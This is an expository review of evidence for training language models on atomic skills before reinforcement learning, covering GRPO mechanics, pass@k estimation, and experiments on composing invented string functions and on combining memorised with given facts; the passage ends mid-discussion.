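# Teaching language models basic skills before reinforcement learning: the evidence for the two-stage recipe

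## What the two-stage recipe claims and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens and then adjust it in several shorter stages, usually ending with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes solutions to problems, an automatic checker marks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. RL of this kind accounts for much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming.

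The two-stage recipe is to teach a model basic skills through text prediction, then use RL to reward it for solving harder problems that need several of those skills at once. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for it in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using experiments with invented string functions. They end the preprint's abstract by recommending base models that have the basic skills. Yuan et al. (2026) go further in the abstract published at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They recommend "base models with the necessary basic skills, followed by RL" with suitable incentives, and expect the resulting skills to "generalize better to complex and out-of-domain problems".

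### The training stages

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, which nobody marks as right or wrong. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it falls as the model predicts better.

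Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion to handle long documents. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than the final stages. The vagueness matters for the recipe because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's mid-training data, so a model can be trained on many worked solutions before formal fine-tuning.

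Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the next token in worked solutions to the target kind of task. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which re-ran the later training stages of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, lists cross-entropy as the objective for both mid-training and SFT, computed in SFT only on the assistant's tokens. A variant called rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model on its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Olmo 3 also has a preference-tuning stage between SFT and RL, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and is not part of the two-stage recipe.

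RL instead trains the model to maximise the average reward of its own answers, often minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. There is no text to imitate, so RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has written it, whereas SFT can train the model on solutions it would never have written.

The base model is the model before RL. In most released systems it has been through SFT, but Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL directly on the mid-trained model so that others could study what the earlier data contributes. They first removed RL problems that overlapped with earlier training data. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, mid-training and training on long documents, and about nine went to everything after.

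### GRPO and the all-fail group

Most of the studies that bear on the recipe use one RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with each other. For each problem the model samples a group of G answers, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

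Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go. DeepSeekMath took its rewards from a learned reward model. Many later studies use a plain check of the answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

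Suppose four of eight answers pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the pass gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

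When every answer fails, all rewards are 0, so each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and by convention the advantage is then 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the objective that depends on reward becomes constant and its gradient vanishes, so only the penalty for drifting, if there is one, still changes the weights. The same happens when every answer passes.

How often this occurs depends on the success rate p and the group size g. If the answers are independent, all of them fail or all pass with probability (1 − p)^g + p^g. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The model can therefore learn from only about one group in 125, though each of the other 124 takes just as much compute to sample. Groups of 64 would raise the chance only to about 6%. Learning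 is still possible at such rates, since a run of 10,000 groups of eight would contain about 80 with a success, but it takes a lot of compute.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, used the formula to calculate the success rate below which more than half of all groups carry no signal. This threshold is 8.3% with eight answers per group, 4.2% with 16, and 2.1% with 32. After long SFT, their three-billion-parameter coding model began GRPO with an 18.7% success rate and fell to 2% by step 200. By the formula, 85% of its groups then carried no signal. However, the formula holds for a single problem, and Aphale and Liu apply it to an average over problems. An average of 2% could also come from a 40% success rate on one problem in twenty and zero on the rest, in which case 95% of groups would carry no signal.

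*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two versions of GRPO over many checkpoints and found that relative performance was lower where the share of all-fail problems was higher (r = −0.86). This correlation fits the mechanism but cannot prove it, because a weaker model would have more all-fail problems anyway.

Engineers have several remedies. *DAPO* (2025) discards problems on which the sampled answers all passed or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. This gives every update a usable signal, but the method does not help with problems the model cannot yet solve. Other methods, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys, build an artificial advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token, or correct some of the wrong answers with outside guidance. The two-stage recipe instead changes the model before reinforcement learning so that it succeeds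 more often.

### Measuring what a model can already do

To tell whether RL added an ability, a researcher has to know what the base model could already do with enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which can be much higher than single-attempt accuracy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

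If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate and k = 128, this is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. So a model that usually fails on a single attempt may still produce correct solutions that RL can find and reinforce.

In practice p is unknown, and the obvious shortcut of putting the observed success rate into that formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

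pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k samples that contain no correct answer. They then average the result over problems. The size of the bias can surprise: with a true rate of 1% and exactly 128 samples, the shortcut comes out at about 56% on average, and the estimator at the correct 72%.

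A benchmark average also hides how success is spread across problems. A model that solves every problem 1% of the time has the same pass@1 as a model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. At k = 128, the first model scores 72% and the second still scores 1%. More random sampling raises scores at large k and lowers them at k = 1, so a comparison before and after RL has to keep the sampling settings fixed.

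A related idea is the model's support, meaning what it can produce. Taken literally, this is not a useful measure, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines empirical support as the set of questions on which a model produces at least one verified success within a stated number of samples. Allowing more samples can enlarge this set. A question with no success in 1,024 attempts may still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so a claim that the base model cannot do something always means that it did not succeed within a given number of tries.

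### Atomic skills, composition and unfamiliar problems

An atomic skill is an operation that a study treats as indivisible. Composition means using several such skills together, with later steps working on the results of earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues use short text-processing functions with meaningless names as their atomic skills. For example, `func_15` puts each character in angled quotation marks, and `func_16` deletes any character that repeats the one before it. Applying `func_16` and then `func_15` to "aab" gives «a»«b». The reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because the quotation marks separate the two a's and `func_16` finds no repeats to delete. A model that knows both functions perfectly can still get the answer wrong if it misreads how the calls are nested.

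The experimenter decides what counts as an atomic skill. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) treats recalling a fact learned in training as one skill, reading a fact from the prompt as another, and answering questions that need both as the composition. In other work, an atomic skill may be a whole school technique, such as finding the roots of a polynomial, which most people would break into smaller steps.

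Improving atomic skills can make all-fail groups much rarer. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, and errors are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of eight samples almost never contains a success. If earlier training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time, and 97% of groups contain at least one success. RL then has successes to learn from, even though the model is no better at combining steps. This is the simplest argument for teaching basic skills first. It assumes that the model attempts the whole chain, because a model that ignores the nesting will fail however good it is at single steps.

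The recipe is also supposed to improve results on out-of-domain problems, meaning problems unlike those in training, but studies use "out-of-domain" for very different things. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built matched training and test math problems that separate three kinds of novelty. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes more complex compositions from new surface contexts.

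| What is new at test time | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The functions combined | RL uses compositions of one set of functions; the test composes another set, which the model learned singly before RL | Yuan and colleagues |
| Depth | RL on two nested functions, test on three or more | Yuan and colleagues |
| Size of the problem, same method | Counting rectangles in an octagon, then in a dodecagon | Sun and colleagues |
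| Need to join separate techniques | Training on common factors of integers and on roots of polynomials, test on the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Sun and colleagues |
| Strategy | Training problems yield to listing cases; the test calls for counting everything and subtracting the excess | Sun and colleagues |
| Task | RL on strings, test on Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number | Yuan and colleagues |
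| Surface context | The same kind of reasoning in a setting that was rare in pretraining | *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* |
| Benchmark | RL on questions related to two English mathematics sets, test on others, some of them Chinese | *DeepSeekMath* |

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the next. A model can go from two nested functions to three by applying the same procedure again, but a change of strategy may require it to abandon the procedure it has just practised.

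### Where the idea comes from

Yuan and colleagues take their inspiration from psychology. In *Acquisition of cognitive skill* (1982), Anderson described human learning as moving from a declarative stage, in which the learner interprets facts about the task, to a procedural stage, in which the knowledge is built directly into procedures for doing it. Part of this change is what Anderson called composition, in which a sequence of productions (condition-and-action rules) collapses into a single production. The parallel is suggestive but loose, because a language model that has learned to compose in the recipe's sense has learned which steps to take and in what order, but may still write out every step.

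Researchers disagree about whether RL creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. DeepSeekMath gave early evidence for the second view. It found that RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K answers but left pass@K unchanged, and concluded that RL had made correct answers the model could already produce more likely. It suggested that this might be because the RL questions all came from the SFT data and the sampling was naive. In 2025, Yue and colleagues made the sceptical case prominent by comparing released models at large k. Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests use tasks the base model can already do, which leaves the model nothing new to learn from RL. The two-stage recipe offers a way to reconcile the two positions by proposing that RL cannot teach a model basic skills but can teach it to combine them.

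### Four claims to test apart

That reconciliation needs four things to be true, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the rest untouched.

Under the two-stage recipe, a model must learn the atomic skills before RL. A direct test is to teach those skills to only one of two copies of a model, then give both copies the same RL on combined problems. If the untaught copy catches up, teaching the skills first was convenient but not necessary. If it fails, the cause may be the missing skills, or it may be that the copy never samples a correct solution during training, which leaves RL nothing to reinforce. Telling these apart takes a further condition, such as giving the untaught copy easier problems or a few complete solutions. Although their advice might suggest a stronger claim, Yuan and colleagues say only that prior atomic skills are sufficient in their setting. They do not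 claim that the skills are strictly necessary, and they leave open whether RL could teach the atomic skills and their combination at once.

The recipe claims that RL then teaches the model to combine these skills. To show this, a study needs combined problems that the base model fails even at large k and the trained model solves. It also needs a control that receives RL on the single skills alone, since more practice on those skills would also improve performance on combined problems. Problems far outside the base model's support provide the best evidence, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. Studies can get around this by training on shallow combinations and testing on deeper ones, which is why depth features so often in these experiments.

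To support the claim about generalisation, RL has to beat supervised training on problems that neither has seen, when both start from the same model and train on the same combined problems. The result depends heavily on which supervised method is used for comparison. DeepSeekMath compared ordinary RFT, which samples its solutions once from the starting model, with an online version that keeps sampling from the current model, and with GRPO, which also pushes down wrong answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, online RFT clearly beat ordinary RFT, and GRPO beat online RFT. A gap between RL and ordinary RFT therefore combines at least two advantages, fresh samples and the use of wrong answers. Those benchmarks resembled the training problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether RL also does better out of domain.

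Finally, the recipe assumes that a known set of skills is enough. Experimenters who invent the functions have a complete list of the skills, but nobody has one for mathematics or programming. A model may pass a test of every listed skill and still fail to combine them. The list may have been incomplete, or combining may be a skill that needs its own training. The failure could also depend on what counts as combining. Nested functions run one after another, while Sun and colleagues required their composed problems to integrate the skills rather than apply them in sequence. RL could therefore succeed on nested functions and fail on integrated problems without the results contradicting each other.

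## Experiments with invented string functions

It is hard to tell which skills RL added to a released model, because nobody knows everything the model practised beforehand. Yuan et al. therefore invented new skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, 25 short text-processing functions with meaningless names, then tested whether RL could teach it to work out nested calls to these functions. The model cannot have memorised the answers in pretraining, because the names mean nothing outside the experiment.

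Yuan, Chen and colleagues propose an "RL compositionality hypothesis", which they also set out in a blog post. Once a model has learned single functions through text prediction, RL on single functions should improve those and little else, while RL on even simple combinations should teach a general ability to combine functions. That ability should carry over to deeper nesting and to functions the model has never practised combining.

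### The two stages

To make the stage 1 data, Yuan et al. generated 50,000 problems, each asking for the output of one function on a random string of three to ten characters. The prompt included the function's Python code. Llama wrote ten answers to each problem. The researchers discarded problems that Llama got right every time, kept the correct answers to the rest, and deleted the code from the prompts. They then fine-tuned Llama for two passes over the resulting set of about 116,000 examples.

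Stage 1 is a variant of RFT in which the model worked out each answer with the code in view and then learned to give the same answer without it. Llama could already delete the vowels from a word when given code that did this, since otherwise there would have been no correct answers to keep. Stage 1 mostly taught it that this operation is called `func_2`.

In stage 2 the prompts showed only the functions' names. The researchers split the functions into two sets and drew the training combinations from one and the test combinations from the other. The test therefore required the model to combine functions it had learned individually in stage 1 but had not practised in stage 2. A problem's level is its number of nested layers, so a Level 1 problem uses a single function and a Level 3 problem nests three functions. The test set had 256 problems at each level from 1 to 8.

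All the RL runs started from the same stage 1 model. One used 50,000 single-function problems, another 50,000 two-layer problems, and a third an equal mix of the two. The model sampled 16 answers to each problem, and only answers with the correct output string received a reward. The researchers name GRPO as the algorithm in the main text and DAPO in the appendix. DAPO fits their description better, since they dropped problems on which the 16 answers were all correct or all wrong.

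The split between training and test functions leaks slightly. The published list has two functions that repeat a string, two that rotate it and two that interlace two strings. The functions in each pair have different code but identical outputs. Wherever the split separated a pair, the held-out function did the same thing as one used in training. This affects at most three held-out functions, so the flaw is minor.

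### One problem worked by hand

One Level 3 problem in the paper's appendix is `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`. The innermost call, `func_2`, runs first and deletes vowels, so "htoek" becomes "htk". `func_14` then doubles every character, giving "hhttkk". `func_10` alternates the case, starting with lower case, so the answer is "hHtTkK".

The stage 1 model answered "hToEk". It applied only one function to the original word, and it used the rule for `func_10` in place of the rule for `func_14`. After RL on single functions, the model deleted the vowels and alternated the case but left out the doubling, which gave "hTk". After RL on two-layer problems, it first doubled every letter of "htoek", including the vowels, then went back to "htk", started again and reached "hHtTkK".

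### Single functions against nested ones

RL on single functions raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90% but left Level 2 below 25% and Levels 3 to 6 close to zero. RL that included two-layer problems raised Level 3 accuracy from about 5% to 30% and Level 4 from 1% to 15%, although the model never trained on a problem with more than two layers. With 256 problems per level, the sampling error is only two or three percentage points.

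The run on single functions also improved the single steps, so better single steps cannot account for the gains at Levels 3 and 4. That run's result matches what Sun and colleagues found in mathematics, where models that had become good at two separate techniques through RL usually failed on problems that required both.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, repeated the comparison with the same Llama model and 24 of the functions. Their starting model had already been through RFT on three-function problems, and it solved 4.8% of new four-function problems. After 300 steps of RL, it solved 14.8% when trained on single functions and 42.6% when trained on three-function problems. RL on composed tasks may also improve the individual skills, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports. In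 the same paper, RL on individual skills did not reliably improve composition.

Even after the right kind of RL, accuracy falls quickly with depth. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time and made no other mistakes would solve 73% of three-layer problems and 66% of four-layer ones, far above the 30% and 15% that Yuan et al. measured. Part of the shortfall may come from the length of the strings. Stage 1 taught the functions on strings of at most ten characters. One function doubles every character and another appends the reversed string, so together they turn ten characters into forty. The model then has to apply the next function to a string four times as long as the longest in stage 1.

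*Debugging code world models* (2026) provides some independent support for this. It applied the same string functions to language models that predict what a program does as it runs. The test kept only the 15 functions with at least 90% accuracy, and average accuracy on these was 95%. Accuracy on nested calls was 75% at two layers and 25% at five. If the errors had been independent, accuracy at five layers would have been about 79%. Accuracy on nested functions for other kinds of data, such as lists and numbers, was still 100% at five layers. So a low score on deeply nested string problems is weak evidence that a model cannot handle nesting.

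### How the mistakes changed

Yuan et al. used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify the mistakes in answers to Level 3 problems. In more than half of the failures before stage 2, the model did not address the composition at all, for instance by analysing one function and stopping. In most of the others, it got wrong how the calls fitted together. This pattern barely changed after RL on single functions or RFT on two-layer problems.

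After RL on two-layer problems, no answers ignored the composition, 28.1% were correct, and the most common remaining failure was a mistake in applying a single function. Single-function mistakes rose partly because the classification counts them only when the model has read the nesting correctly. The "hToEk" answer above contains one, for example, but would be classified as ignoring the composition. This rule cannot explain why the model stopped ignoring the composition, however, and that change is the best evidence in the study that RL affected how the model approaches a problem as well as how often it succeeds.

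### RL against RFT on the same problems

To test whether the gain came from the two-layer problems or from RL, Yuan et al. gave the same stage 1 model several rounds of RFT on two-layer problems. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones. The RFT model reached only 15% on held-out problems at Level 2, the depth it was training on, and never more than 2.6% at Level 3. The model trained with RL on two-layer problems scored 64% at Level 2 and 27% at Level 3.

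The RFT model generated new samples in every round, so stale samples explain less of the gap here than they would with ordinary RFT. The main remaining explanation is that RL learns from wrong answers, which RFT discards.

Learning from wrong answers may matter more than usual in this experiment, because several of the functions often do nothing. Reversing the order of the words has no effect on a string without spaces, and deleting non-letters has no effect on a string of letters. A model that ignores one of two functions will sometimes be right by luck. RFT trains the model to reproduce such an answer as if it were a proper solution. RL rewards it too, but also penalises the same shortcut on every problem where it fails. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but a result from another domain fits it. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*,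 Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned models to write short programs that transform coloured grids. An eight-billion-parameter model learned to compose from two-step examples only if no single step could produce the same result. After training on such examples, it solved 18.3% of two-step test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% after training on examples that allowed a shortcut.

Yuan et al. conclude in their abstract that next-token training on the same data yields none of their findings. Their results support this for the RFT they ran, but not for supervised training in general. Their RFT model could learn only from its own rare successes, whereas Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, built the composed solutions for the model. They first taught a two-billion-parameter model 119 single Bash commands, then had it write the command for each step of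 a longer task, and joined the commands into a pipeline for it to train on. After three rounds of fine-tuning on pipelines of two to four commands, with no RL, it solved 88% of test pipelines of two to six commands. When the test used only commands that had never appeared in a training pipeline, it solved 46%. Joining commands with a pipe symbol is easier than keeping track of a changing string, but it is still composition, and the model learned through supervised training to compose longer pipelines and to use commands absent from the composed data.

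### Transfer to Countdown

Yuan et al. were most surprised that the ability carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic task in which the model must reach a target using each of several given numbers at most once. For 95, 14 and 18 with a target of 99, one answer is 95 + 18 − 14. A problem's level is how many numbers it gives, and the researchers treat two-number problems as the atomic skill.

They compared four models, none of which had any RL on Countdown.

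| RFT on two-number Countdown in stage 1 | RL on strings in stage 2 | Accuracy on three-number Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| No | Single functions and two-layer problems | Complete failure |
| Yes | None | About 17% |
| Yes | Single functions only | About 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and two-layer problems | 35% |

The increase from 20% to 35% is the most important result because the only planned difference between those two models was whether the string problems included nesting. Both had the Countdown training and RL on strings. On four-number problems, the last model scored about 6% and the rest scored close to zero. Each level had 128 problems, so 6% is equivalent to solving about eight of them.

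It is less clear what carried over. The prompt in a string problem lays out the steps for the model to follow, whereas in Countdown the model has to find them. The most common failure before nested RL was to stop after one function, so the model may have learned to keep going until it has dealt with every part of the problem. That habit would be useful and would explain the gain on Countdown, but it is simpler than a general ability to combine skills. A string task that required equally long answers without nesting would help distinguish the two.

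Yuan et al. take the complete failure in the first row as proof that a model needs the target task's atomic skills to use the combining ability. The training data make this doubtful. According to the instructions in the study's code repository, PRIME-RL's *RL-Compositionality*, the Countdown examples in stage 1 were the model's own correct answers to two-number problems, so it could already solve at least some of them. The model in the first row may have failed because it lacked practice in the skill, or because stage 1 and then RL had trained it only on strings, with a different answer format. The original Llama's score on Countdown would show how much the string training had lowered performance.

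In the preprint's abstract, Yuan et al. write that the transfer happens "without compositional training on the target". In the later conference abstract, they write more narrowly that the model had no RL on combined problems from the target task. The narrower wording is safer, because the model had trained by text prediction on two-number problems, and even these require choosing an operation and fitting the numbers into it. The conference abstract reports no experiments beyond those in the preprint's abstract.

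These results come from one source task and one target task. Yuan et al. suggest that the same mechanism could explain why RL on logic puzzles has improved mathematics scores in other work, where pretraining would have supplied the mathematical skills. This is a conjecture, since those studies did not control which skills the model had beforehand.

### Is reranking an illusion?

Yue and colleagues found that the gap in pass@k between released models before and after RL shrank as k grew, which they took as a sign that RL mainly reranks answers the base model could already produce. Yuan et al. call the pattern an artefact of using problems that the base model could already solve. They add that when a benchmark mixes many skills, weakness in one can hide improvement in another.

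They tested this by drawing about 1,000 answers per problem. At Levels 1 and 2, the stage 1 model already scored well when given many attempts. The gap between it and the model trained with RL on a mix of single-function and two-layer problems shrank as the number of attempts rose, just as it had for released models. From Level 3 on, the gap grew with more attempts. At Level 5, it went from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The model trained with RL on single functions alone stayed close to the stage 1 model at almost every level.

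This is a strong reply because a researcher who used the same model and algorithm, but trained only on single functions or tested only at Levels 1 and 2, would conclude that RL merely reranks. A shrinking gap on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what RL can do on harder problems.

The growing gap is weaker evidence of a new ability than it looks. Suppose RL raises the success rate on some problem from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. On a single attempt, the difference is 0.3 percentage points. With k = 1,000 attempts, the trained model succeeds about 95% of the time and the starting model about 10%, a gap of 85 points. At k = 100,000, both almost always succeed and the gap has closed. A gap that grows up to 1,000 samples is therefore consistent with RL having created an ability, but also with RL having made a very rare success thirty times more common. Yuan et al. picked 1,000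 as a practical limit, which is sensible for judging whether a model is useful but doesn't show that the starting model lacked the ability.

There are signs that the stage 1 model could already read nested calls correctly, though it seldom did. It solved many Level 2 problems given enough attempts, and about 5% of Level 3 problems on the first attempt. If every Level 3 problem had a 5% success rate, 56% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one success. RL made this ability reliable, and the model then succeeded at depths where success had been too rare to measure. Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on how the term is defined, but the important result for the two-stage recipe is that accuracy rose a great deal at depths the model had not trained on.

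### What stage 1 can stand for

The recipe is advice about base models and pretraining, but Stage 1 is a short round of fine-tuning on a chat model that had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned. This makes the experiment practical but weakens the comparison.

Although the functions in the experiment were new to Llama, the model had almost certainly been trained on nested function calls, which are common in Python code, a standard part of pretraining data. The study therefore doesn't show whether RL would teach composition to a model with no examples of it in its training data.

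Stage 1 may also have caused some of the problem that stage 2 solved. Each of its 116,000 examples applied one function and then ended. Training on them could easily have taught Llama to stop after one function, which is what the stage 1 model did in more than half of its Level 3 failures. Part of the apparent learning in stage 2 would then be the recovery of an ability Llama had before stage 1. A simple check would be to give the original Llama nested problems with the code in view, to show how well it handled nesting before two epochs of training on single calls.

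Kong and colleagues' results also suggest that single-function examples are a poor way to prepare a model for RL. When they varied the fine-tuning data, examples that used two or three functions together led to better performance than single-function examples, both on new combinations and even on single functions. In another experiment, they left eight functions out of the RL problems, although the model had seen them during fine-tuning. The model then did worse on combinations that included those functions. Adding them back as single-function RL problems did not restore performance on deeper combinations, but adding back combinations that used them largely did. These results mean that the ability to combine functions is less general than Yuan et al.'s hypothesis implies, since it works better for functions the model has practised combining. They are still compatible with Yuan et al.'s finding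 that held-out functions could be combined after RL on others.

### Sufficient under what conditions?

Yuan et al. claim only that atomic skills are sufficient for RL to teach composition. Their string experiments could not show whether the skills are also necessary, because every model had learned all 25 functions in stage 1.

Kong and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model needs to learn the functions before RL. They fine-tuned one model on combinations covering all the functions and another on combinations that left four out, then trained both with RL on the full set. On new three-function problems, the first model scored 55% and the second 36%. If the test drew evenly on all 24 functions, about 42% of the problems contained at least one of the four. If the second model had failed all of those and scored 55% on the rest, its overall score would have been about 32%. Its actual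 score was only slightly higher, so RL probably did little to make up for the functions missing from fine-tuning. The comparison covers one set of functions and a limited amount of RL, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

Teaching a model basic skills may not be enough for RL to then teach it to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of algebra problems did not help unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some composed examples. Ma and Anand likewise found that GRPO did not produce composition after fine-tuning on single steps.

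Even with the string functions, atomic skills are not always enough. Shin and colleagues trained a small six-layer model on chains of one and two of these functions, then ran GRPO on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward, even when they doubled the sampling budget. It failed even though it could apply the functions individually. When a program gave it one function at a time and passed each output on to the next, 77% of the final answers were correct, or about 95% accuracy per step. Shin and colleagues then turned these step-by-step answers into worked solutions, errors included, and briefly fine-tuned the model on them. After that, the same RL steadily improved the model.

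The stage 1 model of Yuan et al. was never in that position, because it could sometimes solve the two-layer problems used in its RL. In their experiment, atomic skills were sufficient only when the model also trained on problems it could already sometimes solve.

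## Experiments combining remembered facts with new ones

Yuan et al. left open whether a model must learn the atomic skills before RL. In *From Atomic to Composite* (since revised and renamed *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*), Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested this with questions about invented people. They conclude that RL can teach a model to combine two skills only if the model has first learned each of them separately.

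The experiments test complementary reasoning, which means answering a question that needs some facts the model memorised in training and others that appear only in the prompt. An assistant that looks up documents has to do this whenever a new document mentions something the assistant learned about in training.

### Invented people and three kinds of test

The researchers defined 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and phone number, and randomly divided them into one set for facts the model would memorise and another for facts given in the prompt. They generated 10,000 biographies for each set, with 5,000 people appearing in both so that a chain of facts could cross from one set to the other. The people are fictional, so these facts cannot have been in the model's pretraining data, but words like "spouse" keep their ordinary meaning.

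Parametric questions need only memorised facts, contextual questions need only facts in the prompt, and complementary questions need both. One published example asks for the phone number of the boss of Justin Martinez's roommate. The worked answer names the roommate, Carl Jarvis, then Jarvis's boss, Frederick Juarez, and gives Juarez's number. A complementary question of this form might require the model to remember who the roommate is and read in the prompt who his boss is.

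The sequence roommate, boss, phone number is the question's path, and the tests differ in how much of the path is new:

- **Seen path:** the training questions included this exact sequence, but about other people.
- **New path of seen relations:** the training questions used all three relations, but never in this sequence. The example above has this label.
- **Unseen relation:** at least one of the relations, say "boss", appeared in no training question. The model may know what a boss is, but it has never practised answering a question about one.

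Most of the experiments used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. SFT trained the model on both the worked answers and the biographies it had to memorise. RL used GRPO and rewarded the model only when its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

### Results before and after RL

Cheng and colleagues tested every model on complementary questions, whatever it had trained on.

| Training | Seen paths | New paths of seen relations | Unseen relations |
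|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on complementary questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| SFT on parametric and contextual questions | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The same separate-skill questions, split between SFT and RL | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| SFT on the separate skills, then RL on complementary questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| SFT on all three kinds mixed | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The model trained with SFT on about 181,000 complementary questions did very well on familiar paths and badly on unseen relations. The model trained on the separate skills, with about 88,000 parametric questions and fewer than 3,000 contextual ones, did poorly throughout. Its test was harder, though, because it had never trained on a question that mixed the two sources, so even the "seen" paths were new to it.

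RL on 12,800 complementary questions then at least doubled its accuracy on all three tests. The same kind of RL added almost nothing to models first trained with SFT on complementary questions. Such a model already answered 90% of seen-path questions, so it had little room to improve on them, but it also barely improved on unseen relations, where it had plenty of room. The order of training therefore mattered most on unseen relations, the test least like the training data.

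The 18% figure is uncertain, because an appendix table gives 7.76% for what appears to be the same training and test, and the text of an earlier version gives 26.25%. The 7.76% must come from a different test set, an average or a misprint, since the unseen-relation test has 918 questions and no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage (71 would be 7.73% and 72 would be 7.84%). If the correct figure is 26%, the model trained on complementary questions would be slightly ahead of the one trained on separate skills before RL. The discrepancy does not undermine the main result, because 51% is well above all three figures.

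### Atomic-first against composite-first

Cheng and colleagues compare two recipes that both end with RL on complementary questions. Atomic-first training begins with SFT on the separate skills, while composite-first training begins with SFT on complementary questions.

In one experiment, the composite-first model received between 10% and 90% of the complementary data for SFT and the rest for RL. The atomic-first model received all the separate-skill data for SFT and the same RL questions. It did better on unseen relations at every split. On seen paths, the composite-first model did slightly better when more than 70% of the data went to SFT. The claim in the revised paper's heading that atomic-first wins "at Every Data Scale" therefore holds only for the harder tests.

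That design gave the two models different amounts of SFT. A fairer version reserved about 90,000 complementary questions for RL and gave each recipe the same amount of SFT data, with the same mix of chain lengths. The amount ranged from about 18,000 to about 90,000 examples, and atomic-first did better at every size. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, since neither the quantity of data nor the length of the chains can explain the result.

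Another possibility is that the atomic-first model simply started RL with higher accuracy. To check this, the researchers trained models on 10% or 20% of the complementary data, which gave them about the same initial accuracy as the atomic-first model. RL on the same 12,800 questions barely improved them. However, models with the same average accuracy can differ in how much they gain from GRPO. A model that always gets familiar paths right and always gets others wrong will gain little, even if its average is respectable.

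Differences in how varied the models' answers were are a less likely explanation. Cheng and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its predictions over more options. Before RL, entropy was nearly equal in a model given 30% of the complementary data (7.18 on the paper's scale) and the model trained on separate skills (7.13). After RL, it fell to 6.11 in the first model and 2.90 in the second.

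The most direct test of whether models need both skills before RL is to teach them only one. Models trained only on parametric questions, or only on contextual ones, stayed weak after RL on complementary questions. Yet they gained more from RL than models first trained on 10% or 20% of the complementary data, which is odd for the theory because those models had practised using both sources.

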